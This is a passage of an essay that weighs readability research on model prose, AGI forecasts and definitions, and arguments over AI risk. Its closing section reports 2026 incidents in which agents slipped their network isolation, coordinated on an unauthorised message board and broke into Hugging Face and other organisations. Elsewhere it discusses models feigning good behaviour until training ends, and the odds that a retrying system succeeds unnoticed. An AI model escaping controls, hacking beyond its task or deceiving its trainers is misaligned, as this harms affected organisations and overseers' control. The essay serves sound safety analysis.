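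These reading times are predictions, since no new readers took part. On texts with known reading times, the model was off by about 15 milliseconds per word, over four times the difference between the two versions. Averaging over 496 pairs cancels random errors but not a consistent bias, which the model could have because the researchers trained and tested it only on text written by people.

Cekini and colleagues also found that words in the rewrites were more predictable from their context, while Clark and colleagues found that models used less predictable word sequences. These results are compatible because Clark and colleagues looked at only two or three words at a time, whereas Cekini and colleagues used everything before the word in the same article. An uncommon word can be easy to predict once the topic is clear. The tasks also differed, and rewriting a news story is closer to writing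 an essay than to a long coding session.

Language models and people can also differ in how well they predict a word. People forget the start of a long passage, while models can still use it. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that mainstream models have become less useful for studying how people predict words. A model's probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to whether a reader can follow its prose.

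*TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-written Hindi, found that text from most models scored as easier to read than human text on standard readability formulas. These formulas rely largely on word and sentence length, so they can't detect an obscure metaphor or an unexplained term.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving people a model's replies and plainer versions of the same replies, timing their reading and asking them what the text meant. Until somebody does this with current models, complaints are the best evidence that readers struggle. They show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

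### A more capable model with easier prose

Claude Opus 5.5 is the clearest counterexample to the idea that greater competence makes models harder to read. Anthropic presents it as a major step up from Opus 5 in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), yet it scored as easier to read than Opus 5 on 19 of the 21 comparisons made by Clark and colleagues. These covered seven measures in three settings, and in eight of them the two models' margins of error didn't overlap. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are the only successive versions of a frontier model that the study compares, so its data can't show that frontier models have been getting harder to read over time.

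Anthropic seems to have tried to make its recent models easier to understand. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports the company's claims that the model is easier to understand and puts key information earlier in its replies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) makes a similar claim about a smaller model. But companies routinely praise their new products, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* had quoted a customer who found that model's responses "clearer and more concise". Later complaints about Opus 5 suggest that its brevity may have been part of what made it hard to understand.

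Figures from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, fit this explanation. According to Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente*, a Romanian report, the average sentence fell from 12.14 words in Opus 5 to 10.03 in Opus 5.5, while the average reply grew from 453 words to 481. One would expect shorter sentences and longer replies if the newer model compressed less. menow.fr's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”* adds that words such as "perhaps" and "probably" became much more frequent. These could be useful if they match the model's real uncertainty, but tiresome otherwise.

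Of the three qualities, grammar has not declined. English allows the constructions that Clark and colleagues counted, even when few people would choose them. Clarity has probably declined in some models' chat and coding replies, though Opus 5.5 has recovered part of the loss. That recovery and the plainer essays suggest that developers can fix the problem through training, and that it is not an unavoidable result of greater competence.

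Humanlikeness is harder to judge, because models without a persona prompt were already easy to recognise in Turing tests. On Clark and colleagues' measures of rare word sequences and unusual verbs, the Llama models and the two Olmo models without reasoning training came closest to the student essays, while the Olmo reasoning model resembled the frontier models. But the trend can reverse here too. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite of articles by ten models and by people on 9,974 topics. A measure of how far a model's overall use of words differs from people's fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as human writers.

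## What did the separation do to estimates of how close AGI is?

For decades, forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) often asked when a machine would pass the Turing test, because the test has a clear result and "general intelligence" has no agreed definition. Once language models could pass for human but still failed simple tasks, forecasters had to decide whether AGI was close or the test was a poor indicator of it. In 2026, their answers ranged from "already here" to about 2050.

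### A bet on conversation

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000 for the winner's chosen charity. Kapor picked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Kurzweil picked the Kurzweil Foundation (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the full rules, which are much stricter than those of any test language models have passed. Three judges each chat by text with one computer and three people they don't know, for two hours per candidate, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the people. If the judges rank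 the computer 4, 2 and 3, for example, its median is 3, which meets the ranking requirement if at least two of the people have medians of 3 or lower.

Under the rules, a computer that judges can't reliably tell from a human counts as having shown human-level intelligence. Kapor accepted that link and doubted only that a machine could pass. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), he wrote that he could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, which he thought depended on recalling facts, but that a smart judge would expose it by asking about human experience. He argued that people rarely write down what they know about bodies and feelings, so a machine could not learn it from scanned books.

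Kapor underestimated what a machine could learn from text, since language models learned from it to talk convincingly about being in love. But the Turing tests they passed were conversations of five or fifteen minutes with ordinary judges, so his bet with Kurzweil remains open. Kurzweil had already declined to count Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy, as having passed, and *How hard should the Turing test be* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

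Forecasters still favoured Kurzweil in 2025. On the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) stood at 85% in September. On the prediction market site Manifold, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor* stood at 60% in July. That market pays out on Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, announces that he has won. Part of the difference may therefore reflect doubt that anybody will organise the 24 hours of interviews.

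### Metaculus's moving date

Metaculus combines the forecasts of its users into a single estimate. In January 2020 it opened the question now called *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). To qualify, one system must do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal
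- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd schemas
- do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play

*On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the GPT-4 period, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one with an opponent looking for weak points. The 2018 final had four rounds, and in each round four judges each spent 25 minutes questioning one program and one person. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver.

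The Loebner Prize ended after 2019, so someone must judge what counts as an equivalent test. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), closed in 2025 with the result "ambiguous". Conversation was once supposed to settle whether a machine had general intelligence, but it is one of four requirements in the AGI question, and it may be what keeps that question open.

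The table shows how the median forecast changed for this question and for a harder one about the first "general AI system". The early figures come from *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a forum discussion, and New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), a blog post. New Savanna does not name the question, but its dates fit the easier one. Two more figures come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* and Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023).

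| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| October 2021 | as late as 2047 | | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | | New Savanna |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | | New Savanna |
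| March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 | Leong |
| February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

The forecast's largest drop came before ChatGPT. One person in the forum discussion suggested that PaLM, a large Google model announced in April 2022, had caused it. New Savanna checked the forecast days after ChatGPT's release and concluded that the release hadn't moved the date by much.

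In March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, the median forecast put weakly general AI a little over two years away. By early 2025 the forecast had moved back to late 2027, and the original date passed without a qualifying system. This is the clearest sign in the record that forecasters expected too much from fluent models, but it is ambiguous, because they may also have realised that nobody was preparing to run a Loebner-style test.

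Between 2022 and 2026, the forecast date for the harder question moved about ten years earlier, while the date for the easier one, weakly general AI, ended where it had been in late 2022. The easier question's date depends on the details of one conversation test, so it is weak evidence of general progress. The 2026 forecast for that question is also very uncertain, with a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026 and a quarter after 1 November 2029.

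### The argument that AGI has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence*, an invited commentary in *Nature*, answered yes. The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. (Leon Bergen, the linguist among them, is not the Ben Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) Their argument, as Johnson describes it for the University of California and as quoted by the philosophy blog post Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here*, goes roughly like this:

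1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. It needs breadth across many fields and real depth within them, but it doesn't have to be perfect, master every field, work as a brain does or outdo people.
2. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer their intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and no single test decides the matter.
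3. Fairness requires the same inference for machines.
4. The evidence comes in three tiers. The "Turing-test" tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier is revolutionary discovery.
5. Current models meet the Turing-test and expert tiers. Hardly any person meets the superhuman tier, so it can't be a requirement.

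Chen and colleagues make an inference to the best explanation. They conclude that the system is generally intelligent because that hypothesis best accounts for the evidence. Turing rested almost his whole case on conversation, but Chen and colleagues place conversation on the lowest tier of evidence and rely heavily on the expert tier, so their argument does not need fluency to prove competence.

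They also answer the usual objections:

| Objection to language models | Answer by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| They state falsehoods | People have false memories and biases too, and often assert them confidently |
| They have no model of the world | A world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if things were different |
| They have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent |
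| They have no body | Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| They need far more examples than children do | A chess master who needed ten years is as good as one who needed one |

### What the critics say

Several philosophers replied that some of these answers assume what they should prove. Commenting on Daily Nous, Will Conner suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. Someone who believes this will deny that the Oracle has general intelligence, so the example can't persuade them. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it human-centred bias when critics bring up tasks that need a body. He is right that the definition and the reply are in tension. Limiting the definition to tasks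 done by thinking alone would remove the conflict, but the claim would then cover less.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, attacked the inference itself. He began with a look-up table like Ned Block's, then made a better point about evidence. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that many people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin argued that knowing how engineers built a machine is likewise relevant to what its behaviour shows, and that taking this into account isn't bias.

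Maudlin's argument works well against the conversational evidence, because models may talk like people only because they learned from people's talk. It is weaker against the expert tier, since models have also solved problems that nobody had solved before.

Chen and colleagues note that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models now provide. This is reasonable because we know a lot about how human abilities go together. Someone who can explain a proof clearly can almost certainly also count the r's in "cranberry" and realize that you have to take your car to the car wash to get it washed. A few good answers from a person therefore let us guess how they would do on thousands of other tasks. We can't generalize nearly as well from a language model's answers, so a fair examiner would need to test more of its abilities separately.

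Errors raise a similar problem. One commenter on Daily Nous argued that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her own answers are likely to be weak, whereas a model's mistakes are "completely" unpredictable. That goes too far, since models' internal probabilities contain useful warnings. But his point is a better objection than the fact that models err, because people also make plenty of mistakes, and their colleagues learn where to check.

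Critics in the field put more weight on reliability. Gary Marcus, who holds that success half the time is no measure of reliability, still disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a different claim that month, calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French outlet Alliancy. His forecast about the method could be right even if current models already counted as generally intelligent by the standard in *Nature*.

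*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the essay, objects to the question more than to the answer. People use "AGI" to mean something close to superintelligence, so using the term for a modest claim about general intelligence suggests science-fiction robots. The post also describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, which makes the answer yes in one sense and no in another. This seems the most useful of the replies, because much of the disagreement disappears once each side lists the abilities it means.

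### Moved goalposts or a faulty proxy?

Many people who think AGI is here accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. In a 1991 interview quoted in TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today*, Kurzweil made an early version of this complaint, saying that each time researchers master an area of AI, people stop calling it AI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (November 2025) gives more examples. Chess seemed to require thought until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news.

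Sceptics reply that the test was a bad proxy, an easily measured stand-in for something harder to measure. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* quotes the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in *Science* that sounding fluent, "like playing chess, is not conclusive proof of general intelligence". Someone who drops a test after a machine passes it may have recognised a bad proxy or may be moving the goalposts. Four kinds of evidence help to distinguish the two.

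Critics questioned both the Turing test and Metaculus's AGI criteria before any system met them. Ned Block and Robert French criticised the Turing test decades before anything passed it. Metaculus first titled its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and later changed this to "weakly general AI", which looks like moving the goalposts. But in April 2022, before a system had met the criteria, Ryan Carey wrote in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that the four tasks were almost solved and that doing them would not be enough to automate all human work.

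A test also deserves less trust when a system passes it but fails at what the test was supposed to predict. Deep Blue could play chess and do nothing else, and GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test depended largely on its persona prompt. These are reasons to doubt the tests even for someone who has no wish to keep intelligence for humans.

A replacement test should be one that ordinary people could pass. Requiring a revolutionary discovery, or no mistakes at all, would exclude nearly everyone, and Chen and colleagues' complaint is fair on this point. A sceptic should also say beforehand what result would change their mind, and then stick to it. Those who said language models could never solve a new problem have been shown wrong. If they now say new mathematics doesn't count, they need a reason that they could have given earlier.

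By these standards, dropping short conversation as proof of general competence was a correction. Some of the demands that replaced it were goalpost-moving.

### Scoring the abilities one at a time

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to specify the abilities AGI requires in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as a system that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, memory and vision, and gave each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

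GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing but none for storing new long-term memories, which it would need to learn a job as a new employee does. This gap isn't visible in a single percentage, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember on Tuesday what someone taught it on Monday. The total also depends on equal weights, which the evidence doesn't require. The separate scores are much more informative than the total, but they are old, since GPT-5 dates from August 2025.

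Other definitions in use differ even more, so their dates are not forecasts of the same event:

| Source | What counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all human cognitive tasks, judged as we judge individual people | Already here |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system that passes four tests | September 2027 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The range and skill of a well-educated adult | GPT-5 at 57% |
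| Forecasting Research Institute | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | None given |

OpenAI's definition of AGI has had legal consequences, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Under an agreement the companies revised in October 2025, an independent expert panel must verify any claim that OpenAI has done so, according to Scientific American.

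In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests), published median estimates that assume AGI arrives before 2100. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI exists. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

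### One record, two timelines

Different definitions of AGI explain much of the range in estimates, but not all of it. People who share a definition still draw different conclusions from the same models because they disagree about what fluency showed and how hard the remaining problems are.

Fluent models made AGI look close to people who had treated conversation as the last obstacle. When the models then made absurd mistakes, some people lengthened their estimates, concluding that fluency had never been much evidence of general competence and that the work had hardly begun. Others concluded that learning language had given models breadth, the difficult part, with little extra work, and that only reliability was missing. Progress in reasoning-trained models encouraged this second group because it suggested that developers could train for competence directly.

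How much reliability someone requires can change a forecast by years. Take Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), with its time horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the doubling time of such horizons at 4 to 4.5 months in its April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR's figure for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. The table shows how long it would take to reach tasks that last a working month (167 hours) if either trend continued:

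| Required success rate | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4.25 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1 | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| 80% | 8.5 | November 2028 | November 2030 |

Neither METR nor the AI Futures Project offers these calculated dates as forecasts of AGI. The dates are based on one model and on mostly software tasks. Two people who accept every measurement could still arrive at dates three years apart, and requiring 98% success would widen the gap.

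The larger disagreement is about whether the trend applies to work that nobody can check automatically. People who expect models' judgment to improve as their mathematics did can read the table almost as a forecast of when AGI will arrive, while those who think reasoning training works only where a checker exists will expect a long delay before AGI even after the horizons pass a month. METR found that models could not yet design a useful evaluation, which gives some support to the second view.

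## Did fluent but unreliable models weaken or strengthen the case for AI risk?

The case for AI risk is the argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, at worst because people permanently lose control of it. Fluent but unreliable models weakened its claim that a powerful machine would misunderstand what people want, but strengthened its claim that dangerous skills could arrive before sound judgement. The evidence is no longer only theoretical, because in 2026 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running programs and using other systems) broke into real companies' computers during tests.

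An AI system can cause harm through incompetence, by trying to do what its user wants and getting it wrong, as when a chatbot invents court cases for a lawyer. It can also cause harm through competent misalignment, by skillfully pursuing something its developers or users don't want. More capable models should cause less harm from incompetence and could cause much more from misalignment. Many arguments about unreliable models use evidence about one kind of harm to reach a conclusion about the other.

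### The older picture

In a 2010 discussion on LessWrong, a sceptic could imagine a machine one day understanding an English sentence, but not controlling Earth's destiny. Another commenter replied that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", much as Einstein was only modestly smarter than George W. Bush. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the main people who developed the case for AI risk, answered "Well said". Someone else objected that people could once have said the same about playing good chess, and would have been wrong.

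The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar claim in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought anyone who built a machine with an adult's understanding of language would probably have built general intelligence already, or be a very short step from it. If so, a machine that could talk like a person could also plan and act like one, and developers would not have long to study fluent but fairly harmless machines.

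The same writers thought it would be very hard to tell such a machine what to do. Yudkowsky argued in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) that English sentences like "make people happy" cannot describe the values a safe AI would need. Soares warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would do what it was programmed to do, which might be far from what its makers intended. MIRI's example was a system designed to cure cancer that steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on.

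Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, conceded that neither of them had predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched people in general scientific ability. He called this "an update to some of our models of AI".

### Can an unreliable system carry out a plan?

Taking control from people would presumably require many steps, such as gaining access to computers, obtaining money and avoiding notice. Even a model that seldom errs at any one step would be unlikely to complete them all without a mistake, so unreliable models would be fairly safe, at least in this respect.

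But this argument assumes that one mistake ruins the plan. A system that can try again, or run as many copies, needs to succeed only once. What limits it is the chance that somebody notices a failed attempt and stops it. Suppose each attempt at a harmful action succeeds 1% of the time, and the system continues until it either succeeds or gets caught (the figures are illustrative):

| Share of failed attempts that people notice | Chance that the system succeeds first |
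|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

Unreliability therefore protects people only if they are watching closely. The table is too pessimistic in one way, because it treats attempts as independent. Models fail some tasks every time, and running more copies would not help with those.

The length of software tasks that models can complete has been growing quickly, so models' unreliability is a reason to expect more time before they become dangerous in this way, but not a reason to think they never will.

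### Knowing human values and sharing them

The best-known argument that language models weakened the case for risk comes from the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he recalls an essay by Yudkowsky in which someone wishes for their mother, who is trapped in a burning building, to be further from its centre, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares described a scene from *Fantasia* as "pretty realistic" as fiction about AI goes. In the scene, Mickey Mouse tells a magical broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. GPT-4 would usually have avoided both mistakes, because it generally did what its user meant.

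Barnett distinguishes between understanding human values, identifying them and caring about them. He uses "identifying" to mean having an explicit function that anyone can consult and that rates any outcome about as an ordinary person would. An AI could understand human values without providing such a function, because it might lie about them or say nothing. Barnett accepts that MIRI's researchers always expected a powerful AI to understand human values and always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But he quotes their earlier writing to show that they also expected identifying values to be hard. He argues that GPT-4 made that problem look much easier, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a reasonable answer.

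In the comments below Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what the AI itself prefers, because human wishes are complicated and complicated preferences are harder to instill than simple ones. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could work but aren't the reason it doesn't. Barnett answered that he had never accused Yudkowsky of expecting a superintelligence not to understand people.

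Much of the thread is about who used to believe what, but it is more useful to ask whether a model that can judge outcomes helps anyone build a safe AI. One commenter summed up Barnett's side as the claim that a programmer could now specify human values very briefly, by calling GPT and asking it what is good. Another replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a brief instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Barnett's defenders objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

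That is a fair answer to the comparison with the phone call, but two difficulties remain. The first is that a judge good enough for ordinary questions may not be good enough for a very powerful system that searches for whatever the judge rates highest. Suppose one in every million options leads to a terrible outcome that the judge rates as excellent. A system that considers 100 options will almost never find one of these, but a system that considers 10 million will find about ten and probably choose one of them.

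The other difficulty is that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong aims. A model with false beliefs about chemistry predicts chemistry badly, so training on prediction tends to remove them, but a model with bad aims could still predict chemistry well. Optimists reply that developers also reward good conduct in post-training, which should correct bad aims in the same way. Pessimists answer that a capable enough model with other aims could work out what its trainers reward and behave well until training ended.

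Much of the disagreement depends on whether this last possibility is true, and good behaviour in training can't show that because both kinds of model would behave well. One commenter reasonably asked the pessimists how they could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not share them. But Barnett had said explicitly that he was not claiming GPT-4 cared about human values, so his argument doesn't depend on the answer.

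Barnett's narrower claim has held up fairly well. By 2026 models could still miss an unstated requirement, as when they advised people to walk to a car wash without their cars, but they rarely took instructions as literally as the broom did. Early fluency also made a safety method possible, in which people read the text a system reasons in. This works only if the text stays legible and reflects what the system is doing. Yudkowsky saw the central role of language models as a small reason for hope, because readable sentences might play an essential part in an AI's thinking. He saw the success of deep learning as a much larger reason for worry, because nobody can easily see how a neural network reaches its answers.

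### AI as normal technology

Another argument for lower risk is based on how quickly people adopt technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They intend the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They contrast this with a view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

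Their prediction depends on the gap between an invention and its widespread use. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a new method, an AI code editor as a product built on it, and individuals making simple apps as early adoption. People later make changes to take full advantage of the technology. Each stage takes organisations time, and he argues that tests of models cannot show whether products are useful. An unreliable model widens the gap between a method and a product, because a company can't easily sell a customer-service agent that gives wrong refunds.

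Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to the genie scenario. They argue that people would let a system make important decisions only after it had performed reliably in less important settings, where a system without common sense would fail. This is a good reason to doubt that a hospital or a power company would hand control to a machine like Mickey's broom. The argument is weaker against a system that behaves sensibly in small matters but badly when the stakes or the opportunities change. It also assumes that people wait for evidence of reliability before they hand over work.

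*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it does not follow that AI resembles earlier technologies or that people can control it without technical breakthroughs. This seems right, because how fast people adopt a technology does not determine what kind of technology it is. Electricity also spread slowly, but an AI system, unlike electricity, might try to get around its safety controls. Slow adoption should limit effects that need many users, such as job losses across an industry, but it does not limit what a system might do inside the laboratory developing it.

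### Hinton's change of view

Language models also became fluent sooner than most experts expected, and some of those experts took this as a warning. The most prominent was Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer thought so.

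In an interview published by the University of Edinburgh, Hinton said many people were dismissing the existential threat from AI as science fiction and language models as stochastic parrots that understood nothing. He thought this was "deeply wrong" and wanted people to understand that the threat was real, though longer-term.

Fluent models impressed Hinton partly because many copies of a model can learn from different material and then share what they have learned, which people can do only slowly, by talking and writing. He also pointed out that models stored far more knowledge than any person despite having far fewer connections than a human brain, and suggested that their method of learning might be better than the brain's. The point about copies is strong, but the point about learning is weaker because models need far more text to learn from than a child does.

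One objection to forecasting a date from the early arrival of language is that language might have been easier than people thought, and other abilities might not be close. People had already made this mistake with chess. Yudkowsky was also cautious in a 2021 discussion with Ngo about what GPT-3's shallow pattern-matching showed. He counted it as some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who had expected larger models to keep improving, but it did not convince him that a vastly larger GPT would match a human.

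Barnett and Hinton were both surprised by how early models became fluent. Barnett took this to mean that people could tell machines what they wanted before the machines were powerful, while Hinton took it to mean that powerful machines might come sooner. Both can be right, because Barnett's claim is about how people could direct AI and Hinton's is about how long they have to learn to do it.

### Misplaced trust and uneven ability

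One argument that unreliability itself increases risk is that people trust fluent systems and start using them before knowing where they fail. In experiments, readers could hardly tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and experienced consultants accepted a plausible but mistaken analysis.

A model's unreliability is a bigger problem when many people use it. A model that gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and gives a million answers a day makes 1,000 mistakes a day. Many organisations using the same model can also make the same mistake in the same week, whereas their employees would have made different ones.

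Fluent but unreliable models strengthen the case for worrying about incompetence, which Narayanan and Kapoor's approach handles well. Companies can test products on the tasks they will do, keep people in charge of high-stakes decisions, and pay for the damage when they don't. Such models are only weak evidence that people will lose control of AI, though a supervisor who is satisfied by a confident, well-written report may miss an agent that has done something it shouldn't.

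The other argument starts from the unevenness of models' abilities. Models have improved fastest on tasks whose results a program can check. A program can tell whether an attack on a computer system worked, but it can't so easily tell whether the attack was sensible. Reasoning training could therefore produce a model that is expert at breaking into systems but has poor judgement about when to do it. On the older picture, a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also have an adult's general grasp of the world, even if its aims were wrong. Criminals could also exploit a model's hacking skill long before any model was capable of a takeover.

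Uneven ability may also make a catastrophe less likely, since a system that excels at hacking may lack the long-term planning needed to take control. Defenders can use the same hacking skills to find and repair weaknesses. Clumsy systems should also cause smaller incidents first, which would warn people in time to act, but this helps only if people notice the warnings and respond.

### The incidents of 2026

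In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests, and that they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The main cause was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

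For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that the agents had coordinated for several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

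| Fact | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents took part in an attack that lasted several days | Counts against the claim that unreliable models cannot carry out plans |
| The main model was for internal research only | Counts against relying on slow adoption for safety |
| OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity | Supports Narayanan and Kapoor's trust in ordinary safeguards |
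| OpenAI missed earlier warning signs | Counts against the hope that small incidents will be warning enough |
| The agents were trying to do well on a test | Supports the claim that harm does not require a hostile aim |

The attack shows that models can work towards a harmful result for days in a field where they are strong, but it is weak evidence that they could take and keep control of anything important. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, so attacking computers was close to what they had been asked to do, and a takeover would require much more than one successful attack on one company.

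People's failure to respond contributed heavily to the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the start of the behaviour to more than two months before the breach. The agents therefore had many chances to try again, and unreliability gives the least protection when agents can keep retrying.

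OpenAI's account is the main source for those earlier months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the outside investigation covered only 7 to 13 July. The claim that public safeguards would have caught the attack also comes from OpenAI's technical report (2026), and the company had an obvious interest in making it. Still, much of the report's plan consists of ordinary measures, such as tighter network access, regular security tests and faster response to incidents. The plan also includes changes to how OpenAI trains its models and monitoring of the text in which models reason, a safety benefit that early fluency made possible.

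Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's Claude models got out of a test. In July, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that Anthropic had traced the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. The models were capable enough to turn that human error into break-ins.

Both companies then slowed down. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in training models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. The Press Trust of India then reported, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, that on 20 September another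 agent had got past its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much wider pause.

These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic assumption about developers, that competition will prevent them from ever stopping. They also support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies respond to accidents. But both companies paused voluntarily, after the damage had occurred, and OpenAI's first round of fixes did not prevent the September incident.

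### Incompetence or misalignment?

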